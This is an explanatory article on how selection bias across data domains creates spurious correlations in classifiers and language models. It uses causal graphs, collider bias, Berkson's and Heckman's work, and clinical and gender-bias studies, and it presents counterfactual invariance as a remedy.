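# Selection bias across domains as a source of spurious correlation, and counterfactual invariance as a remedy

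## Background: predictors, domains and causal graphs

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a model's reliance on an input feature that the analyst considers irrelevant to the answer. For example, a classifier that predicts star ratings from the text of film reviews may change its prediction when someone replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" and leaves every other word the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* and say the prediction changes because Sandler is a comedy actor and Grant a romance actor, so the name is a clue to the film's genre. Such reliance can begin with selection bias, in which the rule for collecting data depends on both the label and the irrelevant feature. This reliance causes errors when the classifier is used on data collected by another rule. As a remedy, Veitch and colleagues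 propose counterfactual invariance, which requires that the prediction would have been the same had the irrelevant feature been different.

An actor's name can greatly affect how a classifier judges a film review. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) introduced ActorCorr, a data set of IMDB film reviews, with software that replaces actors' names with names the researchers choose. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) used ActorCorr to train a classifier on reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly with praise and Adam Sandler's mostly with criticism. The classifier judged 75.9% of unmodified test reviews correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when the inserted name's association matched the reviewer's opinion and fell to 57.4% when it conflicted.

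That classifier was small, but current language models are also sensitive to names. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models recognize mock politeness, renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions and left the dialogue, ranks and relationships unchanged. Four of the five models compared, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.54 and 9.74 percentage points of accuracy on average.

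### Predictors and domains

In the film example, the input X is the text of the review, the label Y is the star rating, and the spurious feature Z is the genre. A predictor is a function f, and f(X) is its prediction. The actor's name is part of X, and genre influences which names a review mentions, so X contains information about Z even if the classifier is not given a genre label.

A domain, or environment, is a setting in which people collect data. Each domain has its own probability distribution over inputs and labels, which Grunenwald and colleagues write as P^e(X, Y) for environment e. Book reviews and tweets could be two domains for the same sentiment classifier, as could two collections of film reviews compiled by different editors.

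The standard way to train a predictor is to minimise its average error on the training data, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. Given n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the procedure looks for the f with the smallest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. When the training data come from several domains, the procedure pools them. Any pattern that lowers the average is worth using, whatever its origin.

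Minimising training error can produce a predictor that fails in a new domain. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that the wording of a review indicates the right label 80% of the time. In the training data, the actor's name does so 90% of the time, and the two cues err independently. The name is then right and the wording wrong in 18% of reviews (0.9 × 0.2), while the reverse holds in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The rule with the fewest training errors therefore follows the name whenever the cues disagree, which means it ignores the wording, and it is wrong on 10% of the training data. In a new domain where the name indicates the right label only 10% of the time, the same rule is wrong on 90% of reviews. A predictor that used only the wording would be wrong on 20% in both domains, but minimising training error does not select it because its training error is twice as high. For this reason,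 Grunenwald and colleagues instead seek the f with the smallest expected loss in the worst domain it might encounter.

The data can't show whether Z is irrelevant. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide that for each application, and they give genre as an example of a feature that may or may not be reasonable to predict from. A company that will only ever score reviews from one site, gathered in one way, may want the extra accuracy that genre provides.

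### Causal graphs and the blocking rules

Whether a pattern holds in a new domain depends on what produced it, and causal graphs are the usual tool for representing this. Each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The graph has no loops, so following the arrows forward never leads back to the starting point. The causal Markov assumption links the graph to data. Under this assumption, as stated in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph except its direct and indirect effects.

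*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates causal structures with three variables, using examples from dentistry. In a chain, A → C → B, higher social position (A) leads to more knowledge of oral hygiene (C), which protects against gum disease (B). Social position and gum disease are correlated in the population, but if no other path connects them, they are unrelated among people with the same knowledge of hygiene. In a fork, A ← C → B, social position (C) is a common cause of owning more bookshelves (A) and, through better dental care, of having less gum disease (B). People with many bookshelves therefore have less gum disease, but among people of the same social position, the number of bookshelves doesn't predict gum disease.

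The remaining structure is the common effect, or collider, A → C ← B, where conditioning on C can create an association between A and B instead of removing one. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* illustrates this with an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections are independent, that each affects one person in ten, and that people attend the clinic exactly when they have at least one of the two. Among the clinic's patients, everyone without an ear infection must have a throat infection, while only one in ten of those with an ear infection also has a throat infection. The two illnesses are therefore strongly negatively associated among patients, even though they are independent in the whole population.

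Statisticians call this step conditioning. It means restricting attention to cases with a given value of a variable, or adjusting for that variable in the analysis. They write A ⊥ B | C when A and B are independent given C. Under the Markov assumption, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the chain this is P(a) P(c | a) P(b | c), and dividing by P(c) gives P(a | c) P(b | c), so A and B are independent given C. The fork leads to the same expression. For the collider the product is P(a) P(b) P(c | a, b). Summing over c leaves P(a) P(b), so A and B start out independent, but they generally become dependent once c is fixed, because the last factor involves both a and b.

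| Structure | A and B without conditioning | A and B given C |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → C → B | dependent | independent |
| Common cause, A ← C → B | dependent | independent |
| Collider, A → C ← B | independent | dependent |

Conditioning on the middle variable thus blocks a chain or a fork and opens a collider. Larger graphs need a rule for whole paths, where a path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives the rule. A set of variables blocks a path if the set contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants (its direct or indirect effects) is in the set. If the set blocks every path between A and B, then A and B are independent given that set. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) explains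 that conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path. In the clinic example, conditioning on receiving a bill from the clinic would do this, since only people who attended receive one.

If all paths between two variables are blocked, the variables are independent, but an open path means only that they are dependent in some model with that graph, as *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) explains. In a particular model, the influences along two open paths may cancel. Researchers usually assume that such cancellation does not occur.

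*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) applies these rules to a medical graph. A hospital wants to detect meningitis from a patient's blood pressure and whether the patient is recorded as taking beta blockers. Both the disease and the drug lower blood pressure. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also leads to heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers, but the hospital has no record of who smokes. Two paths therefore connect the drug to the disease. The fork through smoking is open because the model cannot condition on an unrecorded variable. The path through blood pressure, which is a collider, opens when the model uses blood pressure as an input. A classifier trained to minimise error will use both paths. The path through blood pressure should hold in any hospital because it reflects how the body works, but the path through smoking depends on local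 prescribing habits and may change between domains.

### Potential outcomes

The blocking rules concern what we can learn about one variable from another. A name swap raises the different question of how a particular review would have read if the film had belonged to another genre. We write X(z) for the input that would have occurred had Z been z, with all else left fixed. For a review of a comedy, we observe X(comedy) but not X(romance), which nobody wrote. Bashir and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where each patient has one outcome with treatment and another without it, and no one can observe both. Only the consistency assumption connects X(z) to the data. It states that when Z equals z, the observed input behaves as X(z).

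X(romance) differs from the text of a typical romance review. If the romances in a data set happen to have high ratings, their reviews contain a lot of praise, partly because of those ratings. But X(romance) for a panned comedy would still be a negative review.

Swapping a name is an easy but rough way to imitate a pair X(z) and X(z′), since a change of genre would alter much more than the cast. The edit also changes things that have nothing to do with Z. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 written medical cases and found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference well within statistical noise. A swap test therefore needs a comparison with harmless rewording before its result can be attributed to Z. Yang and colleagues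 still found a clear gender bias after making this comparison on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Predicting a label Y from an input X is causal when X causes Y and anti-causal when Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues, who introduced the distinction, use handwritten digits as an example of anti-causal prediction. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention guides the hand that produces the image. The label therefore causes the input, and a classifier predicts a cause from its effect.

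Veitch and colleagues treat the film reviews as an anti-causal case. The reviewer has a verdict, the star rating Y, and writes the text X to convey it, while the genre Z also shapes the text. Their causal example uses product reviews. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the task is to predict the votes Y from the text X. The spurious feature Z is the sentiment of the review, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. The arrow runs from X to Y because readers vote after reading the text.

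The direction matters because the blocking rules apply differently to the two graphs. In one graph the text can be a link in a chain from sentiment to votes, while in the other it is a collider between rating and genre. An invariant predictor therefore produces a different statistical pattern in each case, and a training method that suits one case can fail in the other or even make the model more sensitive to Z.

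Determining the causal direction requires knowing how the data were produced. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) offers the rule of thumb that whichever of X and Y came first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other in response to it. The paper classes review sentiment as anti-causal. It also shows that the same task can be causal or anti-causal, depending on how the data were collected. Predicting intention from text is anti-causal if writers state their intention and then write, but causal if hired annotators read the text afterwards and label the intention.

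The causal direction is less clear for star ratings than this suggests, because the same person supplies both the stars and the text. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer the order from the reviews themselves. They scored the sentiment of each sentence and compared the star rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average over all sentences, they took this as a sign that the reviewer had weighed the points in the text and then chosen a rating. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they took this as a sign that the reviewer had made a snap judgement and then written the text to justify it. The second pattern, which is the anti-causal one, fitted 44% of Yelp reviews, 46% of Amazon reviews and 61% of app reviews. These percentages are rough at best, because the method relies on a theory from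 psychology and nobody asked the reviewers how they chose their ratings. They still make it doubtful that every rating came before its review, so the arrow from rating to text in the film example is best read as an assumption.

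## How selection makes an irrelevant feature predict the label

A data set of reviews reflects both the process that produced the text and the rule that determined which reviews were included. The selection variable S equals 1 when a case enters the sample and 0 when it does not, so every pattern in the data is a pattern given S = 1. Selection can create a correlation between the label Y and the spurious feature Z when S depends on both. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a data set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the data will have higher ratings, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

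In the graph Y → S ← Z, S is a collider, and anyone who uses the data has already conditioned on it. Y and Z therefore generally become dependent in the sample, as the two infections did among the patients of the ear, nose and throat clinic. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) explain in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that Y and Z need not affect S directly. It is enough for S to be a common effect of two variables, where one is Z or a cause of Z and the other is Y or a cause of Y. In a study of smoking and heart disease, for example, people with a family history of heart disease may be more willing to volunteer. If smoking also affects who volunteers, the association between smoking and disease in the sample will be biased, even though nobody chose participants by their diagnosis.

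### The odds-ratio rule

When Y and Z are binary, a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let p_yz be the share of the population with Y = y and Z = z, and let s_yz be the probability that such a case enters the sample. The odds ratio compares the odds of Y = 1 when Z = 1 with the odds of Y = 1 when Z = 0:

OR = (p₁₁ / p₀₁) / (p₁₀ / p₀₀) = p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁).

It equals 1 when Y and Z are independent. By Bayes' rule, the share of the sample with Y = y and Z = z is p_yz s_yz / P(S = 1). Putting these shares into the odds ratio leaves P(S = 1) twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so it cancels:

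OR in the sample = OR in the population × s₁₁s₀₀ / (s₁₀s₀₁).

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) describes the last factor as the interaction between the two variables on the risk-ratio scale. A positive label multiplies the chance of inclusion by s₁₁/s₀₁ when Z = 1 and by s₁₀/s₀₀ when Z = 0. The odds ratio changes only if these two ratios differ, so it stays the same when inclusion depends on the label alone or on Z alone.

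The clinic's rule, which admits a case exactly when Y = 1 or Z = 1, is an extreme example. Here s₁₁, s₁₀ and s₀₁ equal 1 and s₀₀ equals 0, so the factor is 0 and so is the odds ratio in the sample.

A rule can also depend on both variables and create no association. Suppose that a website keeps 80% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. An editor who looks only at the genre then keeps half of the remaining horror reviews (Z = 1) and all of the others. Each inclusion probability is a product, s_yz = g(y)h(z), and the factor becomes

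g(1)h(1)g(0)h(0) / (g(1)h(0)g(0)h(1)) = 1.

With these numbers the factor is (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 1. If Y and Z are independent fair coins in the population, the sample will be two-thirds positive and one-third horror, but rating and genre will still be independent. Under the blocking rules, rating and genre could be dependent because the path through S is open, but the product form happens to cancel the dependence. The cancellation holds only for the kept reviews. For the discarded ones, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, which give a factor of 2.25.

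Two successive filters, each sensitive to only one variable, therefore leave the association unchanged, while two alternative routes to inclusion usually distort it. Selection can also distort the association when the effects of Y and Z on inclusion are additive. For example, if the chance of inclusion is 10%, plus 30 percentage points for a positive label and 30 for Z = 1, the factor is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.44, and the two variables look negatively related. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) confirms that the interaction on the ratio scale determines the direction of the bias, and that interactions measured as differences or as odds are poorer guides.

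The rule extends to a Z with many values. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) considers a binary label and inclusion probabilities of the form

log P(S = 1 | y, z) = δ₀ + δ₁z + δ₂y + δ₃yz.

If a logistic regression correctly describes how Y depends on Z, selection shifts the coefficient of Z by exactly δ₃. When δ₃ = 0, the inclusion probability is again a product of a function of Y and a function of Z, and the coefficient does not change.

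### Berkson's hospital patients and Heckman's wage earners

The clinic example goes back to Joseph Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). Berkson led the statistics division at the Mayo Clinic. At the time, some doctors were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes because they thought that gall bladder disease and diabetes were related. As Downey recounts in *Jumping to Conclusions*, Berkson constructed a population in which 1% of people had diabetes, 3% had an inflamed gall bladder, and neither condition affected the other. He assumed that each condition made a person more likely to enter hospital. Among the hospital patients, the two conditions were negatively correlated.

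Downey works through a simplified version with a million people. Someone with only diabetes or only gall bladder disease has a 5% chance of entering the hospital sample, someone with both has a 9.75% chance because either disease can lead to admission, and someone with neither has a 1% chance. The sample then contains about 514 diabetics, of whom 5.7% have gall bladder disease, against 13.4% of the other patients. The odds-ratio rule gives the same result, since (0.0975 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39. A doctor who compared patients in this hospital might conclude that diabetes protects against gall bladder disease.

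Berkson's argument was theoretical, and for about thirty years nobody demonstrated the effect in real patients. Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, then used household surveys of illness and health service use to compare everyone surveyed with those who had been in hospital. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reports two of the comparisons, covering 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement were nearly unrelated in the whole group, with an odds ratio of 1.06, but among the hospital patients the odds ratio was 4.06. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio fell from 1.89 in the whole group to 0.37 among the hospital patients.

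In Sackett's counts, the first change arose because 29% of people with both respiratory and bone disease had been in hospital, compared with 7% to 10% of each of the other three groups. This difference multiplied the odds ratio by 3.8, from 1.06 to 4.06. But only five hospital patients had both of these conditions, and only one had both fatigue and an allergic or metabolic disease. If three people with the latter combination had been in hospital instead of one, the second odds ratio would have been about 1.1 instead of 0.37. The surveys make it plausible that Berkson's effect occurs in real hospitals, but they provide little evidence of its usual size.

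Berkson saw no ready way to correct the error without collecting data that would answer the original question anyway. The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in his 1979 paper *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, at the price of stronger assumptions. A typical problem is that economists see the wages only of people who work. Suppose that a person's wage is y = βx + u and that the person works when γw + v > 0, where x and w are measured characteristics and u and v are unmeasured influences. The average wage among workers is then

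E[y | x, w, works] = βx + E[u | v > −γw].

If u and v are correlated, the last term varies with w. A regression that omits this term will attribute its variation to any part of x that is related to w, so a characteristic that affects only whether people work can appear to affect what they earn. Heckman therefore treated selection bias as omitted-variable bias. If u and v are jointly normal and v has variance 1, the missing term is proportional to φ(γw)/Φ(γw), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. An analyst can estimate this ratio from a first model of who works, add it to the wage regression, and recover β. The first model requires data on people who do not work, and the correction depends on the assumed joint distribution of u and v. Later researchers adapted this kind of model to prediction in several domains.

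### One population under two rules

The association that selection creates depends on the selection rule as well as the population, so a different rule can reverse it. Downey shows this by applying invented college admission rules to the real verbal and mathematics scores of about 1,400 Americans who took the SAT, a college admissions test. In the full group, the two scores have a correlation of 0.73. If a college admits everyone with a total of at least 1200, the correlation among admitted students is −0.02. If the minimum is 1320, it is −0.335. If students with higher scores go elsewhere, leaving a college only those with totals from 1200 to just under 1300, it is −0.84. A model that learned to predict one score from the other at one of these colleges would be wrong about the general population, where a high score on one test goes with a high score on the other.

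An example with three binary variables shows how selection affects a classifier. In the population, Y and Z are independent fair coins, so each of their four combinations makes up a quarter of cases. The feature a equals Y with probability 0.75, whatever the value of Z. In the film setting, Y would be the verdict, Z the genre and a the wording of the review. The classifier's inputs are a and Z.

Domain A keeps cases in which Y = Z at a rate of 0.9 and all other cases at a rate of 0.1. It therefore keeps 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 of the population from each of the two matching combinations and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 from each of the other two. Dividing by the total of 0.5, each matching combination makes up 45% of the sample and each of the others makes up 5%. Z therefore equals Y in 90% of domain A. The odds-ratio rule gives (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81, compared with 1 in the population. Domain B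 keeps matching cases at a rate of 0.1 and the others at 0.9, so Z equals Y in only 10% of its cases and the odds ratio is 1/81.

In domain A, a and Z indicate different labels when, for example, a = 0 and Z = 1. This combination occurs with Y = 1 with probability 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125 and with Y = 0 with probability 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of Y = 1, the label Z indicates. In general, a multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of the label it indicates, while Z multiplies them by 9, so the best predictor in domain A follows Z whenever the two features indicate different labels. The same calculation for the other combinations gives the following table.

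| a | Z | Share of domain A | Cases with Y = 1 in A | Share of domain B | Cases with Y = 1 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 96.4% | 15% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 75% | 35% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 96.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 3.6% | 15% | 75% |

In domain A, the better guess is always Y = Z, so the predictor that minimises error there follows Z and ignores a. It is right in 90% of cases in domain A and 10% in domain B. A predictor that follows a is right in 75% of cases in both, because neither domain's selection rule depends on a, and the chance that a differs from Y does not depend on Y or Z.

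More data from domain A would not help, because these probabilities are exact and a larger sample would only estimate them better. The usual checks would not reveal the problem either. A test set held out from domain A would confirm the 90% figure, and comparing the variables one by one would show no difference between the domains, since Y, Z and a each equal 1 half of the time in both. The predictor's confidence is also misleading. When a and Z both equal 1, it assigns a positive label a probability of 96.4%, which is correct in domain A, but only a quarter of such cases are positive in domain B.

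Adding data from domain B helps if there is enough of it. The predictor that minimises error on the pooled data follows a when Z agrees with Y in less than 75% of cases. If a fraction q of the data comes from domain A, Z agrees with Y in 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of cases, which exceeds 0.75 when q is greater than 0.8125. A pool that is 90% domain A therefore still produces a predictor that follows Z.

### Selection, confounding and other shifts

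Even without selection, Y and Z can be associated through confounding, in which an unrecorded common cause U affects both. Veitch and colleagues suggest that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, which would make book reviews more positive and bring them more helpfulness votes. An analyst who has recorded a confounder can remove its effect by conditioning on it, whereas selection bias comes from conditioning that has already happened, and the excluded cases are unavailable for comparison.

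Selection bias and confounding are easy to confuse. Hernán and colleagues point out that epidemiologists use the term "healthy worker bias" for both. If a study of a factory chemical follows only the people still at work, and both the chemical and poor health cause people to leave, the bias comes from selection. If a study compares factory workers with the general population, the bias is confounding, because health affects both who has a job and who dies.

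The data may not distinguish selection from a common cause either, in which case someone has to know how the data came about. Domain A's table of Y and Z would also arise without selection if a hidden fair coin U influenced both variables and each matched U about 94.7% of the time, independently of the other. Y and Z would then agree in 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 90% of cases.

Two simpler changes between domains are covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same, and label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. Selection produces covariate shift when inclusion depends only on the input, and label shift when it depends only on the label. The coin example is not covariate shift because, with a and Z as the input, the probability of a positive label when both equal 1 falls from 96.4% to 25%. It is not label shift either, because the share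 of positive cases that have Z = 1 falls from 90% to 10%. A correction for label shift would reweight the cases to match the new proportion of positive labels, which would have no effect here because that proportion is one half in both domains.

What stays the same when inclusion depends only on Y and Z is the distribution of the input given both of them. By Bayes' rule,

P(X | Y, Z, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | X, Y, Z) P(X | Y, Z) / P(S = 1 | Y, Z).

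If selection depends only on Y and Z, then P(S = 1 | X, Y, Z) equals P(S = 1 | Y, Z), and the two terms cancel to leave P(X | Y, Z). The text of positive horror reviews therefore has the same distribution in every such domain, as does the text of negative comedy reviews, and only the number of each kind changes. This holds whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, but it fails if selection also depends on the text, for instance if the rule drops reviews of fewer than fifty words. If a rule excludes some combination of Y and Z, as the clinic does with people who have neither illness, the sample contains no information about inputs with that combination.

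In a medical example from Subbaswamy and Saria, patients who take beta blockers and do not have meningitis may rarely come to the hospital because a local clinic looks after them. This opens a path from the drug to the disease through S, and the association between them would be different at a hospital with no such clinic nearby. But the distribution of blood pressure given the disease and the drug is the same in both hospitals.

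When a confounder changes between domains, P(X | Y, Z) may change as well. Conditioning on U gives

P(X | Y, Z) = Σᵤ P(X | Y, Z, u) P(u | Y, Z).

The sum stays the same if U gives no further information about X once Y and Z are known. This holds in the anti-causal graph when U affects the text only through the verdict and the genre. It fails if U also affects the text directly, as a reviewer's age might.

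In the causal direction, P(X | Y, Z) can change even if U does not affect the text. Consider product reviews that all express the same sentiment. Half are detailed, whatever the product, and readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or if it is about a book. Where 10% of the reviews are about books, 91% of the helpful ones are detailed. Where 90% are about books, only 53% are, because most reviews without detail are also voted helpful. The label is a collider between the text and the confounder, so the distribution of texts given the label depends on how common books are.

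| What differs between domains | Usual name | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion by the input only | Covariate shift | The label given the input |
| Inclusion by the label only | Label shift | The input given the label |
| Inclusion by the label and Z | Selection on Y and Z | The input given the label and Z |
| The distribution of a common cause U | Changing confounder | The input given the label, Z and U |

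### Selection in clinical prediction

Hospital records are still a common source of training data, and they come only from people who sought care. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) mention the Epic Sepsis Model in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*. Its developer trained the model on data from three healthcare systems, and hospitals across the United States then used it. Researchers later criticised it for performing poorly outside its training data.

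Liu and colleagues wanted to estimate such a loss of accuracy before deployment. They simulated selection among 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, using a rule that included people according to characteristics such as income and insurance. They then trained models on the selected participants and measured the true error on the whole group. The standard way to estimate that error without access to the whole group is to give more weight to the kinds of people underrepresented in the sample, but this works only for characteristics that the analyst can observe in the target population. For characteristics that drive selection but are unobserved there, Liu and colleagues assumed the worst case, which gives an upper limit on the error. This limit was at least as high as the true error in 97% of their tests, compared with 82% for the estimate from ordinary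 reweighting, the next best method.

They also used a real case of selection, comparing MIMIC-IV, a set of emergency patients' records from a single hospital, with All of Us. For predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, their estimated error was close to the error they measured in All of Us.

The simulated tests cover only tasks that Liu and colleagues chose because selection noticeably increased the error, so the results don't show how often selection increases error seriously. The method also assumes that inclusion no longer depends on the disease once the characteristics driving selection are known. This assumption is reasonable when selection is based on income, but it fails in Berkson's hospital, where people are admitted because of the disease.

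### Dates and gender in language models

Much of the text used to train language models passed through another kind of selection. About half of the people born in 1801 were female, but women make up far fewer than half of those with a Wikipedia page, because fame required resources that few women had. The gap is smaller for people born more recently, so birth year and gender are associated in Wikipedia even though they are nearly independent in the world. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) tested whether models had learned this association. In the terms used here, gender is Y, birth year is Z, and S is whether someone's life made it into the data.

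McMilin tested the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that predict a missing word. The first set of test sentences gave a person's stage of life and a year from 1801 to 2011 but no hint of gender, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". A second set replaced the year with a country, and a third replaced it with the name of a Reddit forum. Each set had more than 700 sentences. McMilin then separately added up the probabilities that the model gave to female and male words among its five most likely predictions.

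Later dates made female pronouns more likely. The correlation was above 0.75 in both models, about as high as in models that McMilin had trained further on Wikipedia biographies to bring out the effect. Countries that the World Economic Forum ranks higher for gender equality also made female pronouns more likely, though the relationship was slightly weaker. These correlations are based on averages over 36 sentences per date or country, so they measure how steadily the average rises, not how much any one prediction changes.

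The trend alone doesn't prove that selection caused it. Writers used to say "he" for a person of unknown sex much more than they do now, which would produce a similar trend even if every life had been recorded. The Reddit sentences come closer to testing the mechanism. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT's did not, so only RoBERTa should have learned which forums attract mostly men. BERT's correlation and slope were about a tenth to a fifth of RoBERTa's. But the two models differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, and some forum names are not gender-neutral. McMilin asked for more robust tests of this point.

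*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), a follow-up the same year, tested smaller versions of both models and found no clear trend with size. It also put dates in front of 480 sentences about people in 60 occupations. In one, a doctor told someone that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination. Moving from the earliest to the latest dates changed the smaller RoBERTa's probability of a female pronoun by 41.3 percentage points. When the sentence said "the man" instead of "someone", the change was 0.3 points. The date still affected the probability when the sentence mentioned a man but the missing pronoun referred to the doctor.

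This fits the arithmetic of the coin example. A cue that determines the label outweighs any association with Z, but when the other cues are weak or absent, the prediction depends on Z. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022) shows the same effect in a simulation where two independent quantities determine inclusion and about 5% of cases are included. Selection makes the two quantities correlated in the sample. This distorts the relationship between input and label when the input contains no cause of the label, but hardly affects it when the input does.

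A 2024 version of that paper extended the language tests to models as large as GPT-4 Turbo Preview. A thousandfold difference in model size had little effect on the association between dates and gender, whereas training on instructions and human feedback had the largest effect. McMilin did not try to remove the association. Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved in 2014 that one can recover the population's P(Y | X) from selected data alone only if inclusion is independent of the label given the input. That condition fails here because gender affects inclusion and the sentence doesn't mention gender.

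McMilin used the association between dates and pronouns to detect sentences that leave gender open. If changing the date changes the predicted pronoun, the sentence probably leaves the gender open. With a fixed cut-off, this test distinguished open sentences from those that settle the gender with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds) of about 84% for the large RoBERTa and 85% for a version of GPT-3.5. The figure for GPT-4 was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 correctly recognised every settled sentence but missed about three-quarters of the open ones, because the date seldom changed its prediction. McMilin suggests that the newer models may have seen this well-known set of sentences in training, so their weaker response to dates may not carry over to other text.

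## What counterfactual invariance requires

In the coin example, a change of genre would reverse the prediction of a rule that follows Z but would not affect a rule that follows the wording. Veitch and colleagues turn this difference into a definition. For every pair of values z and z′, they require that, almost surely,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)).

They call a predictor f that meets this requirement counterfactually invariant to Z.

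In words, for any case, the predictor must give the same output on the inputs that would have occurred under any two values of the spurious feature. "Almost surely" allows exceptions only in a set of cases with probability zero. For example, a classifier of film reviews must give a review of a comedy the same score as the review that the same person would have written if the film had been a romance and they had liked it just as much.

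This comparison keeps the trained classifier fixed rather than retraining it on other films. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that f(X(z)) is the output this classifier would have produced from X(z). The definition does not include the true label, so a predictor that gives every review three stars is counterfactually invariant but useless. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for the invariant predictor with the lowest error.

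### Three parts of the input

Whether a predictor meets the definition depends on how Z affects the input X. Nobody could list every aspect of a text, such as its topic, tone and length, and work out the causes of each, so Veitch and colleagues divide the content of X only by its causal relationship to Z and the label Y. X_Z^⊥ is everything that Z does not influence, X_Y^⊥ is everything with no causal link to Y, and X_Y∧Z is the remainder, which has causal links to both. The table shows this division for product reviews, where Z is sentiment and Y is helpfulness votes, and for film reviews, where Z is genre and Y is the star rating.

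| Part | Causal direction (product reviews) | Anti-causal direction (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| X_Z^⊥ | Z does not influence it, but it may influence Y: the topic | Y influences it and Z does not: general words of praise |
| X_Y^⊥ | Z influences it, but it does not influence Y: exclamation marks that readers ignore | Z influences it and Y does not: the names of stock characters |
| X_Y∧Z | Z influences it, and it influences Y: the extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds | Both Y and Z influence it: praise that suits only one genre |

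In the causal direction, sentiment affects helpfulness through the added detail. In the anti-causal direction, X_Y∧Z is the collider between rating and genre. An actor's name can also be part of X_Y∧Z. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, his name depends on both the genre and the quality of the film.

Ordinary training also makes use of X_Y^⊥, because it reveals Z, which selection or confounding has made predictive of Y.

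### Why invariant predictors use only the unaffected part

Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on X_Z^⊥. When there are finitely many possible texts, we can link two texts if there is a positive probability that they are versions of the same case under two values of Z. An invariant predictor must give linked texts the same output, so it must also give the same output to any two texts connected by a chain of links. Texts connected in this way form a group, and a predictor is invariant exactly when its output is constant within each group. The unaffected part, X_Z^⊥, is the group a text belongs to. In the coin example, where the input is the pair (a, Z), changing Z links (1, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 0) with (0, 1), so the group is the value of a.

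The general proof uses the list of all potential inputs, with one X(z) for each value z. The actual value of Z determines which entry we observe:

X = Σ_z 1[Z = z] X(z),

where 1[Z = z] equals 1 if Z = z and 0 otherwise. An invariant predictor gives the same output for every entry, so the list determines f(X) even if we do not know Z. Conversely, if the list alone determines f(X), changing Z has no effect, because it changes which entry occurs but not the list. This converse step needs every value of Z to be possible with any given list, since otherwise the list could reveal Z. The unaffected part is then the information that X and the list have in common.

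The proof assumes that Z is discrete, like a genre or a star rating. If Z is continuous, there are uncountably many pairs of values, and exceptions with probability zero for each pair can together have positive probability. Veitch and colleagues note that a weaker condition, joint measurability of the potential outcomes, also suffices.

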